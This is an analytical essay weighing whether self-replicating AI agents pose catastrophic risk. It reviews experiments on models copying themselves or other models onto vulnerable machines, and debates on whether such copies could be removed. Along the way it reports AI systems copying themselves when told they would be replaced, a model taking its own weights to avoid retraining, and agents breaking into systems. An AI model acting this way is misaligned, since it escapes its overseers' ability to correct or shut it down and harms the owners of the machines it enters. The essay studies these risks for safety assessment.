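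Another test measured whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar hardware. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with nine billion weights got a language model running on eight of the nine types of device they tried. According to Finance.ua, the success rate in this kind of task rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when successive copies of a small Qwen model could pass notes to one another. Small models still made mistakes when they had to combine all the steps.

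The closest thing to a complete test used a simulated network of eight computers. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the other machines and get a working model running on each. It reached all eight in four of its five trials and seven in the other. The machines had no passwords, and GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate, more powerful server.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon afterwards. The first forecast is only about matching GLM-5.2 in simplified tests, and a small model could do that and still be stopped by a password. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a fully autonomous system spreading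 across real household devices.

### Copying oneself and installing another model

In Palisade's experiment, the researchers told Claude and GPT to install the 122-billion-weight Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights were on their developers' servers. The researchers put the Qwen weights on the starting machine. The rise from 6 to 81 per cent therefore measures improvement in Claude's ability to install another developer's model on a machine it has broken into. Air and colleagues included these runs to estimate what open models will be able to do once they catch up with the commercial ones.

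If Claude had started a chain in this way, the next agent would have been Qwen, presumably with Qwen's 19 per cent success rate on the first target rather than Claude's 81 per cent. To copy itself, Claude would also have had to get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems and find hardware that could run them, and the experiment tested neither step.

The Qwen models did copy themselves, as the Fudan agents had. Copying is easier for an open model because anyone can download its weights. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded identical weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine. These results are therefore strong evidence that an open model can reproduce itself on a weakly protected machine, but weak evidence that a commercial model could escape from its developer.

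Guan and colleagues' worm did not always copy the AI along with its software. Only five of the 33 machines in each network represented computers with processors able to run the language model. On the other 28, a new copy consisted of the worm's program alone, which sent its requests to a model running elsewhere. Even for the five, the main experiment used a shared pool of the researchers' processors. In a separate test with real processors attached, the worm set up the model and started a full copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

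It is less clear what happened in Anthropic's test with GLM-5.2. Finance.ua reports that the model deployed "copies" on the eight machines, and DT Next says the test was whether a model could copy itself onto other machines and set up "a working model". This suggests that GLM-5.2 copied itself, but neither account names the model it installed. Because GLM-5.2 was running on a more powerful server, the eight machines may have received a smaller model, as in Palisade's runs with Claude, though neither account confirms this. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that the experiments do not show self-replication. If GLM-5.2 did install another model, the critics are right by the Fudan definition, which requires the copy to have the same functionality as the original.

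An agent might also reproduce without copying any model weights. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, whose character and instructions are stored in a few text files and which run on a language model hosted elsewhere. Such an agent needs only to copy the files and connect them to any suitable model, though it would depend on outside services that could cut it off. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and does not regard such agents as a likely existential threat.

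### Whether anyone told them to

In every successful case so far, copying was part of the task. The Fudan group told its agents to replicate, Palisade prompted its agents to produce a working copy on the target, and Guan and colleagues built copying into the worm's program.

The Fudan group also described one case as self-exfiltration "without explicit instructions". The researchers told the agent to read a notice that a new version would replace it, and to "maintain the system's persistent operation" and keep its processes going during the upgrade. It copied itself to another server. Nobody had told it to replicate, but the notice cited the old version's "self-replication risk" as the reason for replacing it. Copying itself was also an obvious way to keep the system running. The case shows how an ordinary instruction can lead to an unwanted copy, but it is poor evidence that the system valued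 its own survival. In the group's earlier demonstration of escape from a shutdown, the researchers had given the agent even more help by adding code that ordered it to replicate when someone tried to stop it.

Air and colleagues summarise other studies that looked more directly at what models do without being asked. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. In both studies, the researchers set up conditions that made copying attractive.

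AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its evaluations, even though the success rate it measured on replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. These findings predate the strongest models of 2026, and testers can only notice attempts that a system makes while they are watching.

The table gives the answers for each experiment. For RepliBench, the middle columns refer to the separate steps the models had to carry out.

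| Experiment | Main result | Did the researchers ask for a copy? | Did they give access or plant weaknesses? | Did the system copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | 5 and 9 successes in 10 trials | Yes | Yes, the agent was already on the machine | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | 11 of 32 systems succeeded | Yes | Yes, they supplied login details | Yes |
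| Pan and colleagues, upgrade notice | Copied itself | No, but they asked it to keep the system running | Yes, another server was available | Yes |
| Black and colleagues, 2025 | Better than even odds on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, with ten attempts | Only for separate steps | Partly, with some simulated services | Not tested as a whole |
| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT, 2026 | Up to 81% | Yes, a copy of Qwen | Yes, one weakness per target | No, they installed Qwen |
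| Air and colleagues, Qwen models, 2026 | Up to 33% | Yes | Yes, one weakness per target | Yes |
| Guan and colleagues, main runs, 2026 | 61.8% of the network | Yes | Yes, on every machine | The program did, but the model ran on the researchers' processors |
| Guan and colleagues, separate test, 2026 | 68.8% of 32 attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the model |
| Zhou and Freeman, eight computers, 2026 | All eight in 4 of 5 trials | Yes | Yes, there were no passwords | Unconfirmed, possibly another model |

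## Why the ability to copy itself does not make a system catastrophic

Programs that copy themselves have existed for decades. Rohlf (2024) writes in *AI Replication* that early internet worms could reach a double-digit percentage of all connected machines within hours. No worm has ever caused mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The commentary *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* calls the kind of copying the Fudan agents managed a "rather trivial capability". Self-copying AI systems would need something that worms lack to be far more dangerous than worms. People disagree about how much else an escaped system would need and how likely it would be to get it.

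### Ngo's argument, premise by premise

Ngo wrote his 2024 comment in reply to a post that treated ARA as a danger in its own right. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rogue agents would have to live at the fringes of society, because people would keep trying to find them and shut them down.
2. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading developers improve their models, with far less computing power.
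3. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would have to deceive the police and escape ordinary public scrutiny.
4. Meanwhile, people would be deploying millions of other models on purpose, some of them possibly misaligned, and giving them sensitive work such as AI research.
5. So for systems of roughly human ability, ARA is a smaller worry than AI systems that subvert important human institutions.

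Ngo makes an exception for superintelligent systems. He thinks they could do everything the premises describe as difficult, and that ARA by them would be terrible.

Ngo concluded that a rogue agent would be less dangerous than a misaligned model inside a ministry. A rogue agent could still be very dangerous by that comparison, but later in the discussion Ngo made clear that he thought the danger small. He compared worrying about rogue agents to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to invent a weapon far more destructive than nuclear bombs. North Korea could cause trouble, but it would always be the smaller problem and would fall further behind as the others progressed.

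Other participants doubted that people would hunt rogue agents. One put the chance that they would at about 60 per cent, and knew of no country that bans autonomous AI systems that otherwise obey the law. Removing such systems might take the cooperation of dozens of governments, and the public might not care as long as the agents left people alone.

Even if people would not hunt down every self-copying agent, it doesn't follow that copying alone is enough for a catastrophe. Harmless agents that people tolerate are not causing one, and if agents start doing serious harm, people have a reason to hunt them down. An agent that behaves well for years while it gathers strength is a harder case, but it would need patience and planning as well as the ability to copy itself. Slow detection is a more practical worry, since Anthropic took about seven months to notice a break-in by one of its own models.

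The premise about keeping up with the leading developers holds only if rogue agents have to do the research themselves. Some participants replied that agents with good hacking skills could steal the developers' progress, or benefit from the work of people who improve open models. A rogue agent might download a better model every few months. But an agent that replaces its weights with someone else's has not copied itself by the Fudan definition. It would also lose any aims that came from its old weights, unless those aims were also in its written instructions.

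Falling behind the best models matters more for some harms than for others. A system would have to beat its rivals, including stronger AI systems that work for people, to take control of the future, but it would only need enough knowledge to help make a deadly pathogen. Ngo's premise does not cover the pathogen case, though people could misuse the same model to make one without any self-copying.

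Rohlf expects that an agent could cover its running costs through legal work, such as programming or reporting software flaws for rewards, but probably could not pay to train new models. Crime pays better than this work. He puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about 5 million dollars, and cites estimates that North Korea stole between 600 million and a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2022. He thinks a steady income from ransomware could in theory pay for training. North Korea's thefts show that a very large illegal income can survive public attention, but the thieves have a state to protect them.

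Ngo granted that crime by rogue agents would be hard to stop, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. Another participant disagreed, because sellers worldwide offer suitable processors with very few identity checks. But this participant did not expect rogue agents to control even 5 per cent of the world's processors, and agreed that a takeover would probably require significant further abilities, far more resources, or a role people had already given the system in key parts of the armed forces.

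### An update from 2026

Guan and colleagues' worm and the attack on Hugging Face both came after Ngo's comment. Later in 2026, an online post restated his case with these events in mind, arguing that rogue agents in the near future would be very unlikely to lead to an existential catastrophe.

The author's main reason is scale. The leading AI companies already use at least a tenth of all AI computing power and might use more than half within a few years. If a leading model escaped with its weights, millions of similar models would already be at work, many on computer security. The author also expects the best hardware to be hard to steal, because it is valuable and its owners watch it. If a rogue system openly took over a data centre, the owners would probably switch everything off, reset it and start again. A system that used only 1 per cent of a company's processors to avoid detection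 would have to stay small.

The author loosely forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1 per cent of the world's computing power for inference (running trained models), and that they would not advance the most capable models or add to existential risk.

One per cent of the world's inference hardware could still be a large amount. If the total were equal to ten million H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), a figure invented for illustration, one per cent would be 100,000, enough to run a great many agents. Whether those agents could do lasting harm would depend on how well defenders used the other 99 per cent.

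The author allows two main exceptions. First, AI companies might neglect security, test their defences badly or fail to look for hidden intruders. There is already some evidence of this in the Hugging Face attack, which the author blames on negligent arrangements for training models in early 2026. Second, someone might force the companies not to deploy their best models, which would leave defenders without them.

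In a later reply, the author said that the argument was mostly about systems weaker than the best models. The author accepted that a misaligned model skilled enough at hacking and AI research could take over permanently. It might seize its developer's computers while still in training, then take most of the world's AI computing power. This resembles Ngo's exception for superintelligence, but the system would not need to surpass people at everything.

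### Strong models are heavy and light models are weak

If valuable hardware is well guarded, an escaped system has to run on whatever is left, which limits how capable it can be. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that O'Reilly, a security specialist who criticised Palisade's test environments, said sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would also be very noticeable. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Watkins, an expert who does not think a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could currently replicate itself, because it needs too many resources. He is more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up the attacks they already make.

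In Anthropic's test with eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2 installed a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. It did not copy itself because it has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte. None of the other open models in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller ones had a way to ask a larger model for help but could not use it well.

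The gap may close if small models improve as fast as Zhou and Freeman predict, although Tom's Hardware points out that they based their forecast on a general index of AI ability, not on a trend in self-replication. The critics can answer that the same progress will also strengthen the large models that defenders will have.

### What two million television boxes could do

In 2025 Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one controller), took over more than 1.8 million cheap Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Its size gives a sense of how much computing a self-copying system could do on household hardware.

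Zhou and Freeman's group of 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second while running Gemma 4. If every device in a Kimwolf-sized botnet performed as well as those boxes, the sums would be:

- 1,800,000 devices ÷ 15 = 120,000 groups, each running one copy of the model
- 120,000 × 0.39 = 46,800 tokens a second
- 46,800 × 86,400 seconds = about 4 billion tokens a day

At four billion tokens a day, the whole botnet would have little computing power by the standards of a data centre. In a similar estimate, Zhou and Freeman found that a slightly larger botnet, with 133,000 groups, would equal roughly 40 H100s, which Tom's Hardware compares to a few server units of an older generation. A participant in the 2024 discussion guessed that one copy of a very large model might need eight to twelve servers with eight H100s each, or 64 to 96 H100s in all. With the round number used earlier, 1 per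 cent of the world's inference hardware would equal 2,500 such botnets.

Each group would also be very slow, producing about 34,000 tokens (some 25,000 words) a day, and an agent has to write out its reasoning and every action it takes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that at this speed Gemma 4 would need 71 to 150 hours just to get a model running on new hardware.

Most of the assumptions favour the botnet. The tested boxes had four gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for such products. They also shared one local network, whereas hijacked boxes would be scattered across many homes and take longer to exchange data. The calculation assumes that every box is switched on all day and does nothing else.

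Other assumptions understate what a real system could do. It could infect better computers, and it could use ordinary code for routine work, leaving the model to deal only with surprises. By the same figures, a thief with lasting control of five servers, each with eight H100s, would have about as much computing power as the entire botnet, so data-centre hardware would be much more valuable to a rogue system than the infected computers.

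Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 "agent-years" of work. The threat is less remote than this figure suggests, because the copies would work at the same time. One group of 15 boxes would have to double about 17 times to reach 131,000 groups, or about two million boxes. At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, that would take about seven to 15 weeks, provided that the botnet always found new devices and nobody removed any. Worms usually spread faster than this, but most governments take longer to respond.

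### A worm that is good only at spreading

The post that updated Ngo's argument replied to someone who had warned about AI worms. That person responded that comparing worms with the best models misses the point, because worms are specialists. A virus is dangerous because it is good at infecting people and spreading, even though it can do little else. A worm would likewise only need to be good at breaking in, copying itself and avoiding detection.

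The update's author replied that how well a worm can break in depends on the defences. Once strong models have repeatedly attacked a system and others have fixed the weaknesses they found, a weaker worm should fail. This is plausible for companies that do this work. The critic asked how many were doing it, and took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that AI companies were instead running agents without enough supervision.

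A security practitioner in the same discussion estimated that at least two out of three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. The practitioner had already allowed for customers often calling only when they are being hacked, and said hospitals were among the worst. Guan and colleagues also think the world is badly underprepared for AI-driven malware, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

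The practitioner also said that most cybercriminals already succeed with simple, fixed scripts. If so, hospitals are protected today partly by the time and money that extortion takes, not by a lack of clever software. Criminals who want a ransom also have a reason to leave the victim able to pay. A worm that worked on its own would remove some of the labour of extortion. The practitioner's worst case was a person using such a worm simply to do as much damage as possible.

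Another objection is that attackers run their worms on stolen machines, while defenders have to pay for theirs. Guan and colleagues describe the cost of each new infection to the attacker as zero. The usual reply is that owners notice the theft of expensive computing power because they lose money, so thieves have to use unguarded machines. The figures for the television boxes support that reply for heavy computing, but they are less reassuring about the spread of the worm itself, which needs the model only occasionally.

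Defenders can also clean up machines that their owners neglect. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* repeats figures from Zhou and Freeman about Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices. When internet providers quarantined infected homes, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when customers received no notice. An AI worm might rewrite itself in response, which Mirai could not do.

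A worm could also become more capable by using a stronger model already installed on an infected machine, or by stealing customers' access keys to commercial models. Zhou and Freeman expect worms that steal keys effectively to appear after the slower replicators. Stolen keys would lift the limit on the worm's ability, but the worm would then depend on the company that runs the model. The company could cancel the keys, study the traffic or train its model to refuse, though in Palisade's experiment GPT-5.4 refused in only about half of its runs. If the company were slow to notice the theft, the worm could go on using the company's best model.

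### Damage to the internet and catastrophe

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet". The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the warning raised eyebrows among cybersecurity specialists. Even if he is right, hijacking the internet would not by itself be a catastrophe.

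Criminals already use botnets to send spam, plant malware and knock companies offline with floods of traffic. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* also mentions physical damage by hackers, who heated hundreds of refrigerators in French supermarkets and spoiled the food. Similar attacks on hospitals, payment systems and power companies all over the world at once would be a disaster, and people would die. They would become a catastrophe only if the damage lasted so long, in so many countries, that large populations went without food, water or medicine, or if the attacker used its control of computers to gain control of governments. Whether a worm could do either depends partly on how much people could still run by hand and how quickly they could rebuild.

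A system whose goal was to keep spreading would have a reason not to disable power grids and networks, because it would need them too. That reason would not apply to a system with orders to cause destruction, or to one with its own power supply. One participant in the 2026 discussion worried most about understaffed government systems that many lives depend on, but had no idea how well prepared they are.

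Zhou and Freeman recommend making devices harder to infect and preparing "to deal with a world where [replicators] are here to stay". That advice assumes society will keep functioning with rogue copies in it, much as people now live with computer crime.

### What a self-copying system would still need

Rohlf argued in 2024 that a system would need more than autonomy and the ability to run code to take control. It would also need sophisticated hacking skills, which he thought no existing model had, or the reasoning to earn and allocate money by itself. The attack on Hugging Face has made his claim about existing models out of date. But OpenAI's agents did not gain lasting control of anything, so strong hacking skills are evidently not enough either.

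The table lists what a system would have to add to copying, and whether making more copies could provide it.

| Also needed for a catastrophe | Could more copies provide it? |
|---|---|
| Aims or orders that lead to mass harm | Only indirectly, if copies change and the harmful ones spread best |
| Computing power to run a capable model at scale | Partly, but very little from cheap devices |
| Skill that matches the defenders' | Partly, through shared notes and repeated attempts |
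| Coordination between copies over a long time | More copies make it more useful but do not guarantee it |
| A way to kill on a large scale or take control | No |
| Defenders who fail to stop it in time | Partly, since many copies are harder to remove completely but easier to notice |

The aims of self-copying systems are the least certain item. A commenter on *Personality self-replicators* points out that fraud and theft are a small part of the economy compared with honest trade. If that continues, people might be happy to do business with most self-copying agents. Others expect selection to favour copies that spread regardless of the consequences. Ngo regards the general claim that natural selection favours AI systems over people as fairly weak, and one of his opponents agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. A tendency to spread regardless of the consequences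 would make a system more harmful, but it would not amount to a plan for taking power.

There is better evidence that copies can gain skill. According to Digital Trends, the small Qwen model that passed notes between copies in Anthropic's tests kept its gains over five generations. The notes helped with one kind of task, while the model's weights stayed the same. Having many copies can also make up for each one being unreliable, as it did for Guan and colleagues' worm. Repeated attempts work best when failure has few consequences, as it does against an unguarded television box, and less well when one failure alerts the people in charge.

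One participant in the 2026 discussion expected a population of rogue agents to follow local incentives and to be nearly incapable of long-term scheming. OpenAI's agents did coordinate during the attack on Hugging Face, but only for a few days. Keeping thousands of scattered copies to one plan for years would be much harder, because their notes and circumstances would diverge.

Copying itself helps a system least with gaining a way to kill people or take control. A system running on two million televisions could still have no laboratory, no army and nobody's trust. It would have to get these through theft, payment or persuasion, and a system that could do that might well do it from its developer's servers. If it could not do so yet, having copies in many places would at least give it more time to learn.

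## The defence that a self-copying system cannot be switched off

If an AI system does something terrible, the people in charge of it can usually switch it off. They lose that option when copies of the system are running on machines they don't control, and supporters of the red line see this as the main reason to treat self-replication differently from other dangerous abilities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that a system that has copied itself to other machines can escape termination. Researchers drew the same lesson from the Palisade experiments, according to Euronews (2026). Cleaning one machine achieves little if the AI is already running on others.

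This defence is about whether people can undo a mistake, including one they are slow to notice. It does not require the copies to be cleverer or more numerous than the systems that companies run on purpose.

The break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 shows why this could matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search of its records missed the case, and that staff came across it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Nobody had to hunt the model down, because the instance was part of a test that had ended long before. Had it left a working copy on someone else's computer, that copy would have had about seven months to spread. At the slowest rate that Zhou and Freeman estimated for television boxes, one doubling every 150 hours, the copies would have run out of boxes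 before completing the 34 doublings possible in that time.

Ending a run doesn't undo the damage it has done. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published stayed online until the software library removed it. But nothing from Anthropic's four incidents is known to have kept acting on its own.

### Segerie's argument

The post that Ngo was answering in 2024 contains a fuller version of this defence. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-author of *The AI Risk Spectrum*, wrote it with a colleague while working at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

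1. An agent that earns more than its processors cost can pay for more copies. If a processor costs a dollar an hour, the agent has to earn a dollar an hour without help. The population would then grow exponentially, though it would probably level off.
2. If the agent runs on an open or leaked model, people will already have shared the weights so widely that nobody can delete them.
3. Governments could not turn off the internet to stop it, because the supply of food to cities depends on the internet.
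4. Even that would fail. Copies could lie dormant on private computers, people could download the model and start it again, and one survivor would be enough for a new outbreak.
5. Attempts at removal would spare the copies that were best at surviving, so later copies would be more capable and better at protecting themselves.
6. In the long run the copies would compete with people for energy and space, and people would gradually lose control.

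Segerie and his co-author put the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60 per cent if systems reach autonomous replication with *full* adaptation, meaning that they can also hide successfully and resist being shut down. They present the figure as a feeling rather than a calculation. Because it assumes these two further, demanding abilities, their estimate of P(catastrophe | replication) alone should be lower. They expect early replicators to be "very dumb" and think people could stop them if they caused too much disruption, although the response to Covid makes them doubt that people would do it well. They do not expect the first capable replicators to kill everyone either, but are more afraid of the generation after those.

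The second step depends heavily on whether a developer has already published the model's weights. Once it has, it can no longer withdraw the model, whether or not the model can copy itself. Self-replication adds to the problem because a self-copying agent would not need a person to start each copy. But much of the irreversibility comes from publication, which is why Segerie and his co-author worry so much about open models and want a non-proliferation treaty.

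According to Futurism, Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, told *The Guardian* that we are "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could take its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. A commercial model would have to get its weights out before it could copy itself. Palisade's runs with Claude and GPT did not test that step, so they support only the part of his prediction about copying.

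Another participant in the 2024 discussion accepted that the damage could be permanent but doubted that it would amount to a loss of control, at least until robots were common. They imagined a digital disaster on the scale of a major solar flare, with banks failing and almost every connected device under suspicion. People would prize computers that had been offline since before the event, much as they prize steel made before the first nuclear tests because it is free of fallout. The harm would be very large and lasting, but people would still run the world.

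### How hard it would be to remove every copy

The participant who doubted that anyone could easily stop rogue agents from paying for computing power argued that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to eliminate, even with a concerted worldwide effort. This is a narrower claim than Segerie's. On this view, the agents would have to get processors, keep them running, and avoid the people looking for them.

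The participant thought each of these was feasible in a world like that of 2024. AI-capable processors were spread around the world, many in gaming computers, and nobody was tracking them. If the United States and its allies started confiscating them, another country might keep looser rules to attract AI researchers who resented the controls. Small installations use little power, so they are hard to find. If the agents worked in dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security, discovering one would not expose the others. The participant added that governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks very hard to wipe out, even with huge resources. Someone else said they had rented three servers, each with eight H100 processors, without any identity check the week before.

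The participant thought the agents would control only a small share of the world's processors, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. The participant also thought people should not focus on a scenario in which "somewhat dumb" agents cause a massive disaster by copying themselves. The claim therefore supports the word "lasting" in the defenders' case much better than the word "catastrophe".

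The clean-up of the Mirai botnet gives a rough idea of what eradication might involve. The table below combines the share of Mirai infections that remained after 14 days with Zhou and Freeman's estimate of 71 to 150 hours for a model to set itself up on a new group of devices. If each copy made one more copy in that time, the population would grow 4.7-fold in 14 days at the slow end and about 27-fold at the fast end. Multiplying growth by survival gives the net change over a fortnight:

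| Clean-up | Infections remaining | Slow replicator (×4.7) | Fast replicator (×27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers quarantine homes | 8% | ×0.4, shrinks | ×2.1, grows |
| Customers receive no notice | 26% | ×1.2, grows | ×6.9, grows |

Only the slow replicator facing a quarantine would die out. A botnet of two million machines, or about 133,000 groups of 15, would take roughly 24 weeks to shrink to its last group, and every provider worldwide would have to maintain the quarantine throughout.

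The calculation leaves out two things that would help the defenders. The replicators would run short of vulnerable devices, and manufacturers could fix the weakness that let them in. It also leaves out the possibility that an AI worm would change its methods, which Mirai could not do. I wouldn't trust the individual numbers, but eliminating a population is probably harder than reducing it. The Korea Times notes that botnets have existed since the early days of the internet and are still around.

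Zhou and Freeman expect trouble because a replicator carrying its own weights would have "no centralized point to shut off". But an agent such as OpenClaw relies on hosted models, and would stop if every company hosting a suitable one refused to serve it. Even so, *Personality self-replicators* estimates that such agents would be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses, presumably because many companies host models and some would be careless.

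### Which copies would survive

The fifth step of Segerie's argument is a claim about natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued for it more generally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, pass on their traits, and spread at rates that depend on those traits. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions, and that competition between companies and between militaries will favour systems that gain power at people's expense.

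Much of the selection Hendrycks describes happens when people choose which systems to build and use, so it would continue without self-copying. Segerie and his co-author are more concerned with selection by removal, in which people delete the copies they can find and only the ones they can't find remain.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, of which 10 happen to be good at hiding. In each round, defenders remove 60 per cent of the ordinary copies and 20 per cent of the hidden ones, and every survivor then makes one more copy. The ordinary copies shrink by a fifth each round and the hidden ones grow by 60 per cent:

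| Round | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Total | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 507 | 41 | 548 | 7% |
| 6 | 260 | 168 | 427 | 39% |
| 10 | 106 | 1,100 | 1,206 | 91% |

The number of copies falls for six rounds, so the defenders would have good reason to think they were winning. But by the tenth round there are more copies than at the start, and nine in ten are hard to find.

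This can happen without any copy wanting to survive or planning anything, but only if copies differ in ways that later copies inherit. Exact copies of a file have no such differences. If all 1,000 copies had been ordinary, the same effort would have driven their number steadily towards zero.

Ngo did not explain in that discussion why he found the general argument weak, and referred readers to his comments elsewhere. The best reason anyone offered there was that evolution is slower than deliberate design. Defenders can improve their detection tools on purpose, while the copies improve only when a random change happens to help.

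Language models could weaken that reply, because they don't have to wait for accidental changes. The small Qwen models in Anthropic's tests learned from their predecessors' notes, which Digital Trends compares to the biologist Lamarck's theory that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives. Such inheritance would be much faster than selection among random changes. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own program. Anthropic also suggests that a realistic worst case might involve a swarm of different models using different methods, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Such a swarm would have plenty of variety from the outset.

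Removing copies plausibly favours the ones that best evade removal, and the conditions for this may already exist in a crude form. The claim that such selection would push copies towards taking over from people is much weaker, because a copy can survive by being small, needing few resources and being too unimportant to chase. Many successful parasites do little harm to their hosts. Segerie and his co-author expect selection to favour capable copies as well as elusive ones, but a capable copy that uses a lot of computing power is easier to notice.

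### Rogue agents and a pause

Rogue agents could also interfere with a pause in AI development. One of Ngo's opponents agreed with him that autonomous replication was not a compelling threat by itself, and that rogue agents would normally fall behind the leading companies because they have far less computing power. But if governments decided that AI had become too dangerous and forced the companies to slow down, the rogue agents would keep going and could catch up.

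The opponent gave two reasons why rogue agents might be harder to hold back than a company. A company needs human employees, which makes its projects easier to track and shut down. A large population of capable agents would also have a vast supply of skilled labour, which human organisations have always been short of.

Ngo replied that a world able to agree on a big slowdown could also agree to throttle rogue agents, and that the more labour the agents had, the easier they would be to detect. The opponent accepted that this would reduce the risk but thought cutting off the agents completely might be considerably harder than slowing down the companies. A full defence might need measures that organisations would refuse to take, such as releasing many controlled AI agents to compete with the rogue ones for resources, perhaps illegally. The opponent estimated that quite powerful AI systems in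 the wild might make a serious attempt to slow down "20% less likely to work".

This could mean that a pause with an even chance of success would succeed 40 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent if the loss is 20 percentage points. Suppose the loss is 10 points, and that governments seriously try to slow down in 300 of 1,000 futures in which capable rogue agents are at large. The agents would cause 30 of those attempts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. If a successful pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 5 per cent, the 30 failures would lead to between four and five extra catastrophes. The figures are invented apart from the 20 per cent, which is itself a guess, but they show that a substantial effect on pauses can have a modest effect on overall risk. The effect would be larger if people were relying on a pause as their main protection.

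When Ngo wrote in 2024, a serious slowdown was mostly hypothetical. By October 2026 AI companies were themselves calling for one, as Digital Trends reports, so a danger that mainly matters during a pause now deserves more attention. But Ngo's reply is no weaker, because a government that can inspect data centres and control the sale of processors for a pause has most of the tools it would need against rogue agents that depend on data centres. It would have fewer tools against copies on household devices, but those copies would have too little computing power to do much AI research.

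### The botnet warnings of 2026

Amodei's warning in September 2026 brought the idea of AI that nobody can remove to a much wider public. He thought a swarm of AI agents might be capable of a "persistent botnet" in six to 12 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. Persistence matters to the red line's defenders because people can recover from a botnet that they can take down.

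Zhou and Freeman's paper the following month was less dramatic about the form such a system would take. Cybernews quotes their suggestion of a slow "digital slime mold" living on poorly secured machines, along with two alternatives, a skilled hacking model that breaches data centres quickly and a model that cheats people out of computing credits. They expect some agents to run outside human control in future, but say this goes beyond what their experiments show. By advising people to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay", they accept the defenders' point that such systems can't be removed.

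According to Geo News (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis and that he found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the paper. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in its warning, which concerns open models that compete with its own. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems.

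Martin's criticism is fair as a comment on the experiments, none of which came close to showing a botnet that could survive a determined clean-up. It is weaker against the argument about irreversibility, which concerns what would happen after a replicator escaped, not how soon one will. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, thought that an AI system able to spread without relying on a central service might be difficult to contain, even though Anthropic had tested its models under controlled conditions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the likelihood was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Her view seems the most reasonable of these on present evidence.

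### Weak replicators as a warning

If the first replicators are weak, they might do some good as a "warning shot", which in AI safety means an event alarming enough to change what people do but small enough for them to recover from. One suggestion in the discussion of *Personality self-replicators* was that meeting bumbling replicators first would be better than facing effective ones with no experience. Internet providers would practise quarantines, manufacturers would fix their devices, and governments would find out which of their powers worked. The Indian Express reports that Zhou and Freeman similarly expect slow replicators to be a "bellwether" for faster ones.

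This helps only if weak replicators appear before strong ones. The evidence on household devices suggests that they might, since small models are slow and clumsy. But that order isn't guaranteed, and a strong model that escaped from a careless developer would give little warning. Segerie and his co-author were most uncertain about whether convincing warning shots would come before the point of no return.

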